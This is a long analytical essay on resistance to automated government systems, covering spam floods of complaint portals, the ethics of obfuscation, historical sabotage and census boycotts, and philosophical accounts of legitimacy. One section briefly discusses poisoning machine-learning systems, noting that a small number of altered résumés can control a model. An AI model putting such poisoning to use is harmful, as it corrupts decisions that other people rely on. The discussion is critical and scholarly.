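Bailey's office took the form down on 21 April. Washington Blade's *Missouri AG’s office removes online anti-trans complaint form* (2023) reported that his spokesperson, Madeline Sieren, blamed "far-left activists" for trying to "hack our system". St. Louis Public Radio later obtained records of the form's first 48 hours, which included more than 400 emails. KBIA's *Instead of complaints, Bailey’s trans tip line flooded with pro-trans support* (2024) reported that the records contained no evidence of hacking. One email started with the *Bee Movie* script and ran to more than 2,800 pages, but most of the early replies defended the clinic or complained about Bailey and his form. The records stop well before the viral posts of April, so they do not show what most people sent over the whole month.

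The flood probably closed the form, since the office gave it as the reason, but it did not protect the clinic's patients. Within weeks the legislature banned such treatment for minors. The law seemed to exempt those already receiving it, but in August Washington University, which ran the clinic, stopped treating them too because of the legal risk.

The US Department of Education opened a similar portal, "End DEI", on 27 February 2025 to collect reports of diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in schools. The department planned to use the reports to identify "potential areas for investigation". The Advocate's *Trump and Moms for Liberty open snitch line for DEI in schools* reported that people flooded the portal with film scripts and charity newsletters.

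This portal also disappeared, but apparently for a different reason. Alabama Daily News' *‘End DEI’ school complaint portal launched in February now offline* (2025) found that it had last worked on 13 May. The department pointed to a federal court order of 25 April, won by the National Education Association, a teachers' union. The portal had stayed online for about two months despite the flood of spam before the order, so the lawsuit is the better explanation. Anyone who had seen only the spam and the dead link might have credited the spammers.

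Some opponents used the portal without submitting false reports. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *How To Use So Called End DEI Portal* (2025) warned people not to send in good examples of inclusive teaching, because that would give the department easy targets, and encouraged them to report real discrimination instead. Like false reports, these reports would have taken up staff time, but an official who read them would also have learned what the senders thought the department should investigate.

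Plausible false reports are harder to filter out than obvious junk, such as a film script. Suppose an office receives 100 genuine reports and 9,900 false ones, and its filter removes 99 per cent of the false reports without losing any genuine ones. That leaves 100 genuine reports and the 99 most believable false ones. Investigators could then spend about half their time on schools or doctors that nobody had really complained about.

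### Who pays for false data

The best-known defence of obfuscation comes from the privacy scholars Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum. In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, they follow an imaginary woman through her morning in a city, where cameras film her in the lift, at the cash machine and on the train while her phone logs her movements. She cannot refuse all this and still live a normal life. In an earlier paper, *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, they argue that misleading data gives people in her position some protection, even if it only makes good data slower or more expensive to separate from bad. They see it as a weapon for people who know much less about the data collectors than the collectors know about them.

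Jotwell's review of Brunton and Nissenbaum's book on obfuscation lists the moral problems they take up, including dishonesty, wasted resources, damage to shared systems and free-riding. They answer that obfuscation is justified when the means are proportionate to the ends, and that people have to decide politically how much each is worth. But someone who secretly adds false data has made that decision alone. Another review, *Hiding in Plain Sight* in Issues in Science and Technology, says obfuscation has its uses but that the two overstate their case. *Privacy's Trust Gap* calls the privacy obfuscation provides second-best to rules that make collectors handle data safely. Brunton and Nissenbaum would probably accept that, since they recommend obfuscation mainly to people who lack such rules.

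A more serious objection is that other people may need the data to be accurate. Shoppers who swap loyalty cards to hide what they buy do little harm to anyone except the shop, but false calls to a child abuse hotline could delay help for a child in danger. In Missouri, any genuine complaint from a parent about a clinic arrived among thousands of jokes, as did messages from parents defending it.

Poisoning can also shift a burden onto people who took no part. Suppose an agency investigates the 1,000 claims with the highest risk scores each year. If 200 of those claimants teach the system to give them low scores, the agency will investigate 200 other people instead, some of whom may be poorer or less well organised. Where there is no fixed quota, the harm to others can be much smaller. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a study of listeners who coordinate changes to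 their playlists to influence a music service's recommendations, which found that the service still works almost as well for everyone else.

False data is easiest to justify when people give it about themselves, they cannot leave the system that collects it, and nobody else relies on it. It is hardest to justify when they accuse someone else, because an invented report about a named school, for example, could bring investigators to teachers who have no dispute with the sender.

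### When false data can carry a message

DeVrio and colleagues mention Uber and Lyft drivers who thought their fares were too low and switched off their apps together to make it look as if there was a shortage of drivers. Fares went up, as the drivers wanted. But the pricing system would have reacted the same way if they had all gone offline for an unrelated reason, so the tactic could work without anyone at either company understanding their complaint.

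Hidden poisoning is even less informative, because it works best when nobody notices it. To learn anything from it, an official would have to discover that people had changed the system on purpose, then find out how many took part and what they wanted. Those people have good reason to hide what they did, since the agency could remove their data and retrain the system.

Even if she did discover it, she couldn't tell from the size of the effect how many people were behind it. At an open protest she can at least compare the turnout with what she expected. But fewer than 125 altered résumés were enough to control a model, and one person could have produced them all. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that resistance will reveal misalignment with public values. If a governing AI used complaints to learn what citizens want, a small group could pull it away from what everyone else wants, and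 it would appear from the records to be responding to the public.

A public announcement can restore the message, but only if officials can check it. The group has to explain what it objects to and what would satisfy it. It also has to show that it caused the change in the data, because otherwise anyone could claim credit. It could do this by leaving a dated statement with a newspaper or lawyer beforehand. If members want officials to know how many they are, they have to sign their names, which exposes them to punishment.

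A group that announces its plan in advance gives the operator a chance to filter out its data. If it reveals what it did only after the system has changed, the effect lasts longer because the operator has to find the altered data and retrain, but officials will have been making decisions with a distorted system in the meantime. Either way, the group gives up some of its power over the system in order to be understood. This is some evidence that the members are sincere, since people who only wanted to cheat would have kept quiet.

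People who openly withhold their data avoid much of this difficulty. If 5,000 residents sign a statement refusing to share their records with an agency, officials know how many object and why, and nobody has to work out which records are false. But people can do this only where refusing doesn't mean losing something they need, such as a benefit.

Visible false data falls somewhere in between. Howe's *Surveillance Countermeasures* treats obfuscation partly as a form of expression. The person who sent the tip line 2,800 pages beginning with the script of *Bee Movie* was clearly not making a sincere complaint about a clinic. The submission plainly expressed contempt for the tip line, but it did not explain what the sender objected to. Becky Hormuth, the mother of a transgender son, did explain her objection when she wrote to the same tip line. According to KBIA, she accused Bailey of trying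 to "bully and dismiss" her and her husband's rights as parents.

Both messages went to an office that publicly blamed activists and hackers for its troubles. The jokes made that account easier to believe. The public learned how many of the early replies were sincere only after reporters obtained them under Missouri's public records law.

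## How authorities have answered resistance

Even the clearest objection changes nothing unless someone in authority acts on it. Governments have punished resisters, secured systems against them, made concessions or changed the law, often several at once. In the oldest cases, private employers owned the machines, so these cases show how a state reacts to sabotage but are only indirect evidence about automated administration.

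### The Luddites

In March 1811, stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire began smashing the hand-worked knitting frames of employers who paid too little or used untrained workers to make shoddy goods. They signed their letters with the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Within about a year they had destroyed roughly a thousand frames, and workers in Yorkshire and Lancashire were attacking other machines.

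Parliament responded mainly with punishment. Frame-breakers could already be transported to a penal colony for up to 14 years, and in March 1812 the Frame-Breaking Act made frame-breaking punishable by death. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the disturbed districts. After trials at York in January 1813, it hanged 17 men for crimes that included the murder of a mill owner, an attack on a mill and armed robbery.

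Employers made more concessions. E. P. Thompson notes in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that by February 1812 most Nottingham hosiers had agreed to pay better prices, which helped to end the attacks there. But thousands of soldiers had also arrived by then, and the death-penalty bill was before Parliament, so it is hard to tell how much the pay rise contributed.

The knitters then petitioned Parliament for a bill to regulate their trade. The Commons passed a weakened version in the summer of 1812, and the Lords rejected it. Parliament therefore had a written account of the grievance within months of the first attacks, so uncertainty about what the frame-breaking meant cannot explain its refusal to act.

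### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing, which separates grain from its husk, was the main winter work of English farm labourers and supplied up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much as by hand. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began a wave of arson, threats and machine-breaking in the name of another invented leader, Captain Swing. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, and attacks on 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

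Caprettini and Voth examined whether threshing machines caused the unrest, since a bad harvest and news of revolutions abroad might also have done so. They searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for the machines in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with at least one.

That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers sowed less wheat on heavy clay. Unrest could not change the soil, and before 1830 heavy-soil parishes had about as much unrest as others. With other characteristics held constant, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with none.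 If soil affected riots only through the machines, each recorded machine led to about 6.4 riots (0.218/0.034).

The figure of 6.4 riots per machine is too high to take literally. The records contain about 600 machines, which would imply some 3,800 riots, more than took place. The figure is probably inflated because most machines left no record. Crowds attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one. If the records included one machine in nine everywhere, each actual machine would account for about 0.7 riots, which is still a large effect.

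The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns as in those further away. Caprettini and Voth suggest that labourers who could find other work left instead of rioting, which fits Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice. They treat this result as tentative.

The authorities disagreed about how to respond. Magistrates in Norfolk publicly advised farmers to stop using threshing machines and to raise wages. In December the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, rebuked magistrates for such concessions and insisted that threshing machines deserved the same protection as other machines. The army put down the riots. Courts passed 252 death sentences, of which 19 were carried out, and sentenced about 500 people to transportation.

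Sabotage may still have slowed the machines' spread. *Rage Against the Machines*, the 2017 working-paper version of the study, reported that in riot areas farmers adopted new technology more slowly for decades and patenting also slowed. This finding is weak evidence because the published article omits it. If it is right, the riots had more effect on farmers who feared for their barns than on the government.

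### Did the riots help to pass the Reform Act?

The riots may also have changed electoral law, which had nothing to do with threshing. In 1830 at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote, and large industrial cities such as Manchester had no members of parliament of their own. The Whigs wanted a limited reform and the Tories opposed it. In March 1831 a reform bill passed its first big vote in the Commons by 302 to 301, and the Whig government called an election that was in effect a referendum on the bill.

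Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether nearby riots had moved votes towards the Whigs. They counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the share of seats the Whigs won in 1831, allowing for earlier support and local conditions. Each additional riot was associated with a Whig share 0.47 percentage points higher. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. The riots also did not predict the 1830 election result, which came before most of them, so they are less likely to have simply broken out in places that were already turning Whig.

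The Whigs' average share of seats rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. Aidt and Franck credit the riots with about half of this rise, but their main estimate implies about a third. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which at 0.47 points each comes to about 4.5 points.

They also made estimates two to five times as high, some of which used the travel time from Sevenoaks, where the riots began, to isolate the riots' effect. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, attributes the gap between the two sets of estimates to a failure to allow for nonlinear effects that vary between places. He concludes that the historical evidence does not support the claims that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill or that fear of revolution drove voters to the Whigs.

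Another weakness of the travel-time method is that it relies on the riots having spread along the roads. *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell, 2021) finds that news of the riots travelled through personal and trade networks, not transport networks. Distance from Sevenoaks could still predict riots, but the reason would be that people trade mostly with their neighbours.

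The smaller estimate does not use travel time, so these objections do not apply to it, but it could be wrong if riot areas differed in ways the data do not capture. Aidt and Franck calculate that such differences would have to be about two and a half times as important as those they measured to explain the whole result. Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023) offer a different explanation of the Act, in which reform made taxpayers confident that their representatives would control a stronger state, including new police forces. Both explanations could be partly true.

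The labourers gained little. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to more property owners and better-off tenants, but not to them. Both parties had supported putting down the riots, and in 1834 Parliament made poor relief harsher. So even if the riots did move votes, voters seem to have been reacting to the danger of revolution rather than to the labourers' complaint about winter work.

### West Germany's first census boycott

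Resistance to the West German census of 1983 was much easier to understand. Parliament had approved the census a year earlier without controversy. Every household had to answer questions on topics such as work, education and housing, or risk a fine. Local authorities could then use some of the answers to correct their population registers, and other agencies could receive individual records without names.

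A movement to boycott the census appeared in January and February 1983, as Frohman (2012) recounts in *Only Sheep Let Themselves Be Counted*. Ministers blamed a small number of "enemies of the state", but in a survey for the interior ministry that autumn, 45 per cent of the population disagreed that everyone should complete the form. Even among supporters of the governing conservatives, 31 per cent disagreed. Half of all respondents opposed the census because they feared misuse of their data.

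Conservative and liberal opponents mostly went to court. The constitutional court received 102 formal complaints, including one from a local official of the conservatives' youth wing who described himself as certainly no opponent of the state. Gisela Wild, a lawyer who brought another complaint, asked the court to stop the census until it could rule. She argued that nobody could undo the harm if the count went ahead and later proved unconstitutional, whereas stopping a lawful census would only delay it.

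On 13 April, two weeks before the planned count, all eight of the court's judges voted to suspend the sharing of census data, and five voted to suspend the whole census. Officials had been so sure of winning that they were preparing to send out fines. Someone had bombed a registry office in Braunschweig on 11 April, but the complaints were already before the court, so the bombing cannot have prompted the case.

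### The right to informational self-determination

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* began with the fact that computers now let officials store personal details indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them into a profile that the person concerned could not check or control. Because an answer that looks harmless on its own may be revealing when linked to other files, the court held that no personal data could count as insignificant any longer.

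Such profiles can do harm even if nobody misuses them. People who cannot tell who knows what about them may try not to attract attention. For example, someone who expects the authorities to record her presence at a demonstration may stay at home. The court saw this as a loss to democracy as well as to her, because a free society depends on citizens who take part. It therefore derived a new right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of human dignity and personality. Under this right, people may in principle decide whether to disclose their personal data and how others may use it.

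The state may restrict this right for an overriding public interest, but only through a clear and proportionate law with safeguards. If an agency collects data to make decisions about individuals, the law must specify what the data are for. The court allowed more freedom for statistics, because nobody can foresee every use of a census. But officials must keep the answers confidential and make them anonymous as soon as possible.

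Under this test, the court upheld most of the census, including the questions and the duty to answer them, provided that parliament added safeguards such as written information about people's rights. It struck down the provisions for correcting population registers and for transferring individual records to other agencies for administrative use. Those provisions mixed statistics with administration, so people could not foresee where their answers would end up.

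The Federal Constitutional Court also gave a practical reason for protecting the data. Statistics need truthful answers, and people who do not trust the state with their data may not give them. The court warned that distrust would make people less willing to cooperate over time. It treated the risk of noncompliance as a reason to improve the system, but did not treat the boycott as a vote against it. The judges noted that even law-abiding citizens were worried, and attributed part of the worry to misconceptions about the census.

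It is hard to say how much the boycott influenced the judges. Frohman thinks they learned from the public debate, and notes that the official privacy commissioners criticised the census more sharply as the boycott grew. But Ernst Benda, the former conservative interior minister who presided over the case, had already published much of the argument in 1974. The boycott may have done more to bring the issue before the court than to change the judges' minds.

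The ruling forced parliament to revise laws on the police, identity cards and population registers, among others. BvD (2023), an association of data protection officers, calls it one of the most influential decisions in modern data protection law and says it still inspires courts abroad.

### The second census boycott

Parliament passed a new census law in 1985, and the count began in May 1987. Many people were uneasy about it. According to *Volkszählung und innere Sicherheit*, a critical account by the civil-liberties group Humanistische Union, 40 per cent of people in Dortmund had not taken part in a trial count in 1986. Shortly before the real count, the interior minister said that more than 40 per cent of citizens were worried about data security.

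This time the authorities relied much more on punishment. By the end of April there were about 1,000 boycott groups, and the Greens, who had entered parliament in 1983, took a leading role. Police banned information stands, confiscated leaflets and carried out at least 150 raids in Rhineland-Palatinate alone. A raid on a boycott office in Berlin set off a riot that left 100 people hurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Opponents of W. German Census Riot in Berlin*. Other opponents bombed a registry office in Leverkusen and tried to bomb a statistical office in Oberhausen.

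In 1987, police forces also entered boycotters in a national database of suspected political offenders. The federal privacy commissioner later found that about three-quarters of the 21,000 names should not have been there without further evidence. Some of the people listed had only snipped the number codes off their census forms. The court had warned in 1983 that people might give up protesting if the state kept records of their protests.

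The fines weakened the movement, and in October 1987 the constitutional court declined to hear new complaints. By the spring of 1988 most cities reported a boycott rate below 1 per cent. Cities had a strong financial reason to pursue the remaining boycotters. Hamburg officials, for example, estimated that the city would lose 3,000 marks in federal funds for each uncounted resident. Where people still refused, officials could take their details from the population register.

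The census's official response rate was close to 100 per cent, although more than 40 per cent of people in the country had been worried about the data. The accuracy of the answers is unclear, because many Greens had encouraged people to return forms with subtle errors and nobody knows how many did. The census was still useful. In West Berlin it found well over 100,000 more people than the registers listed, all of whom needed housing and services.

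Critics felt cheated, and one wrote in the Berlin weekly die andere (1991) that essentially the same project had gone ahead, with the comparison of census and register now running in the opposite direction. But the direction was important, because the court had objected to moving census answers into files that officials used to make decisions about people. The more serious complaint is Frohman's finding that census offices widely and intentionally ignored the precautions the court had required.

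The court had removed the worst provisions, which also made the rest of the census harder to resist. Moderates who had opposed the 1983 census had won most of what they wanted. The remaining opponents, mainly on the left, struggled to explain why anyone should break a law that most people now considered constitutional.

### England's exam grades

In August 2020 the British government abandoned the algorithm that had replaced A-level exams, four days after the results came out. Teachers in England had sent the regulator, Ofqual, a predicted grade for each pupil and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. Ofqual feared that the predictions were too generous, so for most classes its algorithm did not use them. It used the school's results in recent years, adjusted for the current pupils' earlier exam results, to calculate how many of each grade the school should get, then assigned those grades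 in rank order.

Suppose 60 pupils at a school took history in the previous three years, and six got an A but nobody got the top grade, A*. If this year's 20 pupils had similar earlier results, the class would get two As and no A*. Suppose also that the teacher predicted an A* for the best pupil and As for the next five. The best pupil would drop to an A, however good her work had been. The second would keep her A, and the other four would drop to a B or lower.

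Benjamin (2022) reports in *#FuckTheAlgorithm* that the algorithm lowered almost 40 per cent of grades. It especially disadvantaged strong pupils at schools with weak records. In very small classes, where past results were a poor guide, Ofqual relied on teachers' predictions. Private schools have more small classes, so their pupils were more likely to keep generous grades.

Pupils received their results on 13 August and protested in London within days. Some of their placards called for "people not postcodes", and others attacked the prime minister and the education secretary. Campaigners prepared a legal challenge. The government first defended the system and promised easier appeals, but on 17 August it agreed to give each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's.

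Scotland had already withdrawn a similar system on 11 August, which made England's harder to defend. Ministers also faced a deadline, because results for 16-year-olds were due on 20 August. They could quickly adopt the teachers' grades, which were already on file. The switch raised the share of A-level grades at A or A* from about 25 per cent in 2019 to 38 per cent, and universities had to find room for students they had turned away.

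### Hong Kong's lampposts

Hong Kong's government began installing "smart" lampposts in 2019, with sensors and cameras that it said would monitor traffic, weather and air quality. That summer, a bill to allow extradition to mainland China set off months of mass protest. On 24 August, demonstrators in the district of Kwun Tong sawed down one of the lampposts and damaged others. They feared that the lampposts would recognise their faces, although officials said they could not.

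Officials made some concessions on the lampposts. Before the attack, they had promised to hold back several functions that raised privacy concerns, and they later chose to do some of the cameras' work with sensors that cannot identify people. They responded more harshly to the protest movement. Police arrested more than 10,000 people, and in October the government banned face masks at protests, which removed the simplest protection against cameras.

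A Hong Kong court ruled the mask ban unconstitutional in November 2019, but the city's highest court upheld it a year later. In June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law. Under that law, sabotaging transport, or electronic systems that run public services, can count as terrorism and carry a life sentence. In 2024 the police began installing 2,000 new street cameras.

The lampposts were a minor target in a struggle over who should govern Hong Kong, so the security law should not be read as a response to them. But the case shows what can happen to a privacy complaint when the people making it also threaten the government's hold on power.

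### Why some governments gave way

| Case | Could a court stop the system? | Who lost, and what political weight did they have? | Alternative available | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–13 | No | Skilled workers, few with a vote | Regulating the trade | Troops and a death penalty; some pay rises |
| Swing riots, 1830–31 | No | Farm labourers without a vote | Threshing by hand | Troops and mass trials; some farmers gave way |
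| German census, 1983 | Yes, and it did | Everyone; opposition in all parties | Postponing the count | Suspension, then a new law |
| German census, 1987 | Yes, but it declined | Everyone; active opposition mainly on the left | Incomplete registers | Raids and fines |
| Exam grades, 2020 | Possibly, but no ruling came | Pupils and their parents, across the country | Teachers' grades | Reversal in four days |
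| Hong Kong, 2019 | Only briefly | Protesters with wide support but no power to replace the government | Less intrusive sensors | Arrests and a security law; some design changes |

**Courts** made the biggest difference in 1983, because one order could stop the whole census. Australia's tribunals also ruled against Robodebt, but each ruling covered only one person's debt, and the government could ignore the reasoning. In Hong Kong, the ruling that struck down the mask ban was not final. A court is most useful to people resisting an automated system if it can suspend the system for everyone and the government has to obey.

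The timing of elections explains much less. West Germany had just held a general election before each census, and Britain's next one was still years away when the exam grades came out. Hong Kong's opposition won 17 of the 18 district councils in November 2019, but those councils could not change the government, which later cut their elected seats to less than a fifth of the total. Farm labourers in 1830 could not remove the government either, however close the election was. Whether the people who lost can eventually remove the government seems to matter more than when the next election falls.

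The exam case fits the idea that governments give way when the losers are visible and sympathetic. Every pupil with a lowered grade found out on the same morning, and many lost a specific university place. But sympathy alone is not enough to make a government give way. The Luddites' neighbours protected them, and a large part of Hong Kong supported the protesters.

A **cheap alternative** helps to explain how quickly a government gives way once it has decided to. Ofqual already had the teachers' grades, and postponing a census costs far less than abandoning it. But in 1812 Parliament could have regulated the knitting trade at little cost to the state, and it made frame-breaking a capital crime instead. I did not choose these six cases at random, and they are too few to separate four explanations that overlap so much.

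In most of these cases people used sabotage alongside lawful pressure, so it is hard to tell what the sabotage achieved. The Luddites also petitioned Parliament, lawyers and privacy commissioners argued for the same side as the German bombers, and most of Hong Kong's protesters did not damage lampposts. The exam pupils won the fastest and most complete reversal without breaking anything. The research on the Swing riots comes closest to measuring the effect of violence separately, and its best evidence is that the riots frightened some voters into supporting a reform that excluded the rioters.

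## What gives an automated system the right to rule

The outcome of a fight over an automated system does not show whether the government had the right to use it, because governments have sometimes defeated people who were right to resist and given way to people who were wrong. Philosophers disagree about where that right comes from and how strongly resistance counts against it.

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims for disability benefit a year. Its caseworkers used to get 1,200 wrong. A model now decides the claims, and independent audits confirm that it gets 500 wrong. Yet in an anonymous survey, 6,500 of the claimants say that the model has no right to decide their claims, and some of them refuse to fill in its forms. The model lacks accepted legitimacy among claimants. Whether it also lacks justified legitimacy depends on which account of legitimacy is right.

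### Consent

John Locke argued in 1690 that nobody can come under another's political power without his own consent. A. John Simmons builds on Locke in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999) by separating two questions that others often merge. A state is justified if having it is morally better than having no state. It is legitimate towards a particular person only if she has actually consented to it. Similarly, a passer-by does not owe a gym a membership fee just because the gym is worth having.

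On this account, the model may be well worth having, but it has no authority over the 6,500 people who reject it, and probably none over most of the other 3,500. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) points out that consent must be informed and voluntary, and a claimant who cannot pay her rent without the benefit has no reasonable alternative to the model. People with little money have the fewest alternatives, so by this standard they are the most likely to live under illegitimate systems.

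But hardly anyone has consented to the human caseworkers either, or to the state that employs them. David Hume raised this objection in the eighteenth century, when he argued that most governments began in violence, without their subjects' consent. Simmons accepts that existing states therefore lack legitimacy towards most of the people they govern. If he is right, the 6,500 refusals are not evidence of a fault particular to the model. Consent is a better test for services that people can easily do without, such as an optional chatbot that helps them complete a form.

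### Service

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz returned to the question of how anyone can be justified in subjecting their will to another's. He argues that a legitimate authority serves the people it directs. Under his "normal justification thesis", a person normally has authority over someone who is likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to her if she follows that person's directives than if she relies on her own judgement. A patient following a pharmacist's dosage instructions is a simple case. Raz adds that getting the decision right must be more important than making it oneself, which excludes choices such as whom to marry.

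On Raz's account, authority can vary with the person and the question, so an accurate benefits model can have authority over an official but not over the claimant whose case she is deciding. The official has a duty to pay people what the law allows. If she decides as well as the old caseworkers did, following the model cuts her mistakes from 12 to 5 per cent, so it has authority over her. The claimant may have information that the model lacks. If its decision requires her to repay money for weeks in which she supposedly had a job, and she knows that she was unemployed, she would do worse by deferring to it, however accurate it is on average.

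Resistance matters here only as evidence of poor service, and in this example it is weak evidence. Suppose that 450 of the 500 claimants with wrong decisions reject the model, as do 6,050 of the 9,500 with right ones. Those who reject it are then nearly five times as likely to have a wrong decision as those who accept it, which is a good reason to check their files first. But 93 per cent of those who reject it received the right decision.

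Stone and Mittelstadt object that being good at something does not entitle anyone to do it for other people. A careful investor might manage a reckless friend's money far better than the friend does, but she still has no right to take over his bank account. Hershovitz (2003) argues more specifically in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Citizens of a democracy make the rules as well as live under them, so a citizen who had no say in a rule has a complaint even if the rule is good.

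### Democratic authorisation

Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) starts from that complaint. People disagree about what justice requires, and everyone's judgement is biased towards their own interests and experience. Christiano argues that a society can publicly treat its members as equals only by giving each an equal say. Someone who defies a fair democratic decision puts her own judgement above that of her fellow citizens. But a majority has no authority to remove anyone's basic rights, and its authority is weaker over a minority that loses nearly every vote.

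If the legislature authorised the benefits model by law, set its aims and gave claimants an effective appeal, the model keeps its authority despite the 6,500 refusals. The claimants are a small part of the electorate, and each had the same vote as everyone else. If a manager bought the model from a company and nobody with democratic authority approved it, it lacks authority even if every claimant likes it. Resistance proves little either way, although people may resist because their appeals were ineffective. It also matters whether benefit claimants are the kind of permanent minority that Christiano has in mind.

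Software can introduce rules that no legislature considered. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes a benefits system in Colorado that applied more than 900 rules without the public notice and comment that US agencies normally have to allow. It denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, which broke state law, and it made officials ask applicants whether they were beggars. In such systems, programmers usually introduced the wrong rules by mistake. A claimant in Colorado who refused to answer the question about begging was defying a programmer's rule, even if she didn't know it.

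Stone and Mittelstadt consider democratic authorisation the most promising account for automated decisions. They answer the objection that voters know too little about the technology by comparing its regulation with that of insurance. Parliament licenses insurers, sets capital requirements and bans discrimination, but does not calculate individual premiums. It could likewise set limits for a benefits model and leave the technical choices to experts. They concede that money and education give some citizens far more influence than others, and conclude that authorisation confers more legitimacy the closer a country comes to equal influence.

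### What power is for, how it works and who holds it

Lazar combines several of these concerns in three questions about any governing power: what it is for, how its holders use it, and who they are. He thinks a good answer to one cannot make up for a bad answer to another, except in rare emergencies. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, often reaches reasonable conclusions by careful procedures, but Lazar denies that it has authority to govern, because Facebook alone decided to give it that role. He thinks the community that lives under a power must authorize it through democratic procedures.

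The US government's No-Fly List has a purpose few people object to, keeping terrorists off aircraft, but it illustrates a bad way to exercise power. Calo and Citron report that the matching program confused people with similar names and caught toddlers and military veterans, and that the government would not tell people whether they were on the list. Rahinah Ibrahim, an architect, waited ten years for a judge to rule that she should never have been on it.

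Accuracy alone doesn't settle what the benefits model's power is for, because someone must still decide which errors are worse. Two versions might each make 500 mistakes, but one wrongly refuses 400 people and wrongly pays 100, while the other does the reverse. Someone who thinks leaving a disabled person without money is worse than wasting public funds will prefer the second version, and someone who fears that waste will turn voters against the whole benefit may prefer the first.

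John Rawls hoped that governments could justify their use of power with "public reasons", which all reasonable citizens can accept whatever their religion or philosophy. He meant this mainly for constitutional basics. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that such reasons often don't settle the details officials have to decide, such as acceptable error rates. Somebody then has to choose between options that reasonable people could reject, so it matters more who makes the choice.

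On Lazar's account, the 6,500 refusals might point to any of three problems. Some claimants may think the model rejects too many people, some may have received no explanation, and others may object to a private company setting the threshold. The agency would have to ask them to find out which. His questions also apply where nobody can refuse, as in his imagined city whose software makes breaking the rules impossible.

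| Account | What gives the right to rule | Does the accurate model have it? | What the 6,500 refusals prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Each person's free and informed agreement | Not over those who refuse, and over few of the rest | That it has no authority over them |
| Service | People act better on their own reasons by following it | Over most officials, but not over claimants who know more than it does | That it may be serving people badly |
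| Democratic procedure | Authorisation by equal citizens, with a way to contest decisions | Only if a legislature authorised it and appeals work | Little, unless people resist because appeals have failed |
| Public justification | Good ends, fair process and a properly authorised holder | Accuracy alone is not enough | That there may be a fault in the ends, the process or the holder |

Authorisation seems the best test of whether a system that people cannot avoid has the right to rule. Consent is too strict a test, because almost no government has its subjects' actual consent. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a foreign company could supply an accurate model as easily as an elected government could. Accuracy still matters, because even a properly authorised model does serious harm if it is usually wrong.

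### Legitimate agencies with new powers

Stone and Mittelstadt accept that an agency with the right to decide claims can use many automated systems without new authorisation. Similarly, an employer with a lawful power to hire does not need a new mandate for every tool it uses to sort applications. But they argue that automation sometimes creates a new relationship of power, either because someone new is making important decisions or because the power itself has changed, and that the old authorisation does not cover this new relationship.

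Their main example is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants to help judges decide whom to detain before trial. Its developer, Northpointe, gained influence over decisions that had belonged to the state. Judges' power changed too, since they could now rely on a score whose workings they could not fully inspect. The courts were as legitimate as before, but nobody had authorised Northpointe to decide what should count as high risk.

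The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that AI needs no separate legitimation when it operates within an already coercive system and does not extend that system's reach. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that separate legitimation is needed whenever a new person exercises the power. That seems too strict. A court that adopts a new edition of a psychiatric handbook also lets outsiders influence whom it detains, and few people would want a vote on every edition. Their argument is more convincing when a contractor makes a choice that the legislature would have debated if it had known about it, such as how many innocent people to detain to prevent one crime.

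### Agencies that give up their expertise

Calo and Citron think that automation can undermine the case for having an agency at all. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, but agencies make many binding decisions. The usual defence of this is that modern government needs expertise and quick adjustment, which legislatures lack. An agency that hands its decisions to software it does not understand has given up both, so Congress might as well hire the software company directly.

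In 2016 Arkansas replaced the nurses who assessed how much home care disabled people needed with an algorithm. The algorithm reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Some severely disabled people went for hours without food, medicine or a toilet. When claimants sued, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked and often lacked the expertise to detect the errors the claimants had found. The agency and its suppliers blamed each other. A court stopped the state from using the system.

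An agency that automates its decisions can find it hard to return to human judgement later, because the staff with the expertise may have left. Michigan expected MiDAS, the system that falsely accused many people of unemployment fraud, to eliminate 400 of the 1,200 jobs at the agency that used it.

Calo and Citron acknowledge that their cases come from lawsuits and so may be the worst examples, or only the ones that reached a court. They also accept that officials could become experts in their own systems, but after two decades of failures they doubt this will happen. Coglianese (2021) is more hopeful, arguing in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that machine learning, used responsibly, could serve expert decision-making and democratic accountability better than agencies do now. He worries more about a loss of human empathy, but concedes that bureaucracies run by people can also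 be cold.

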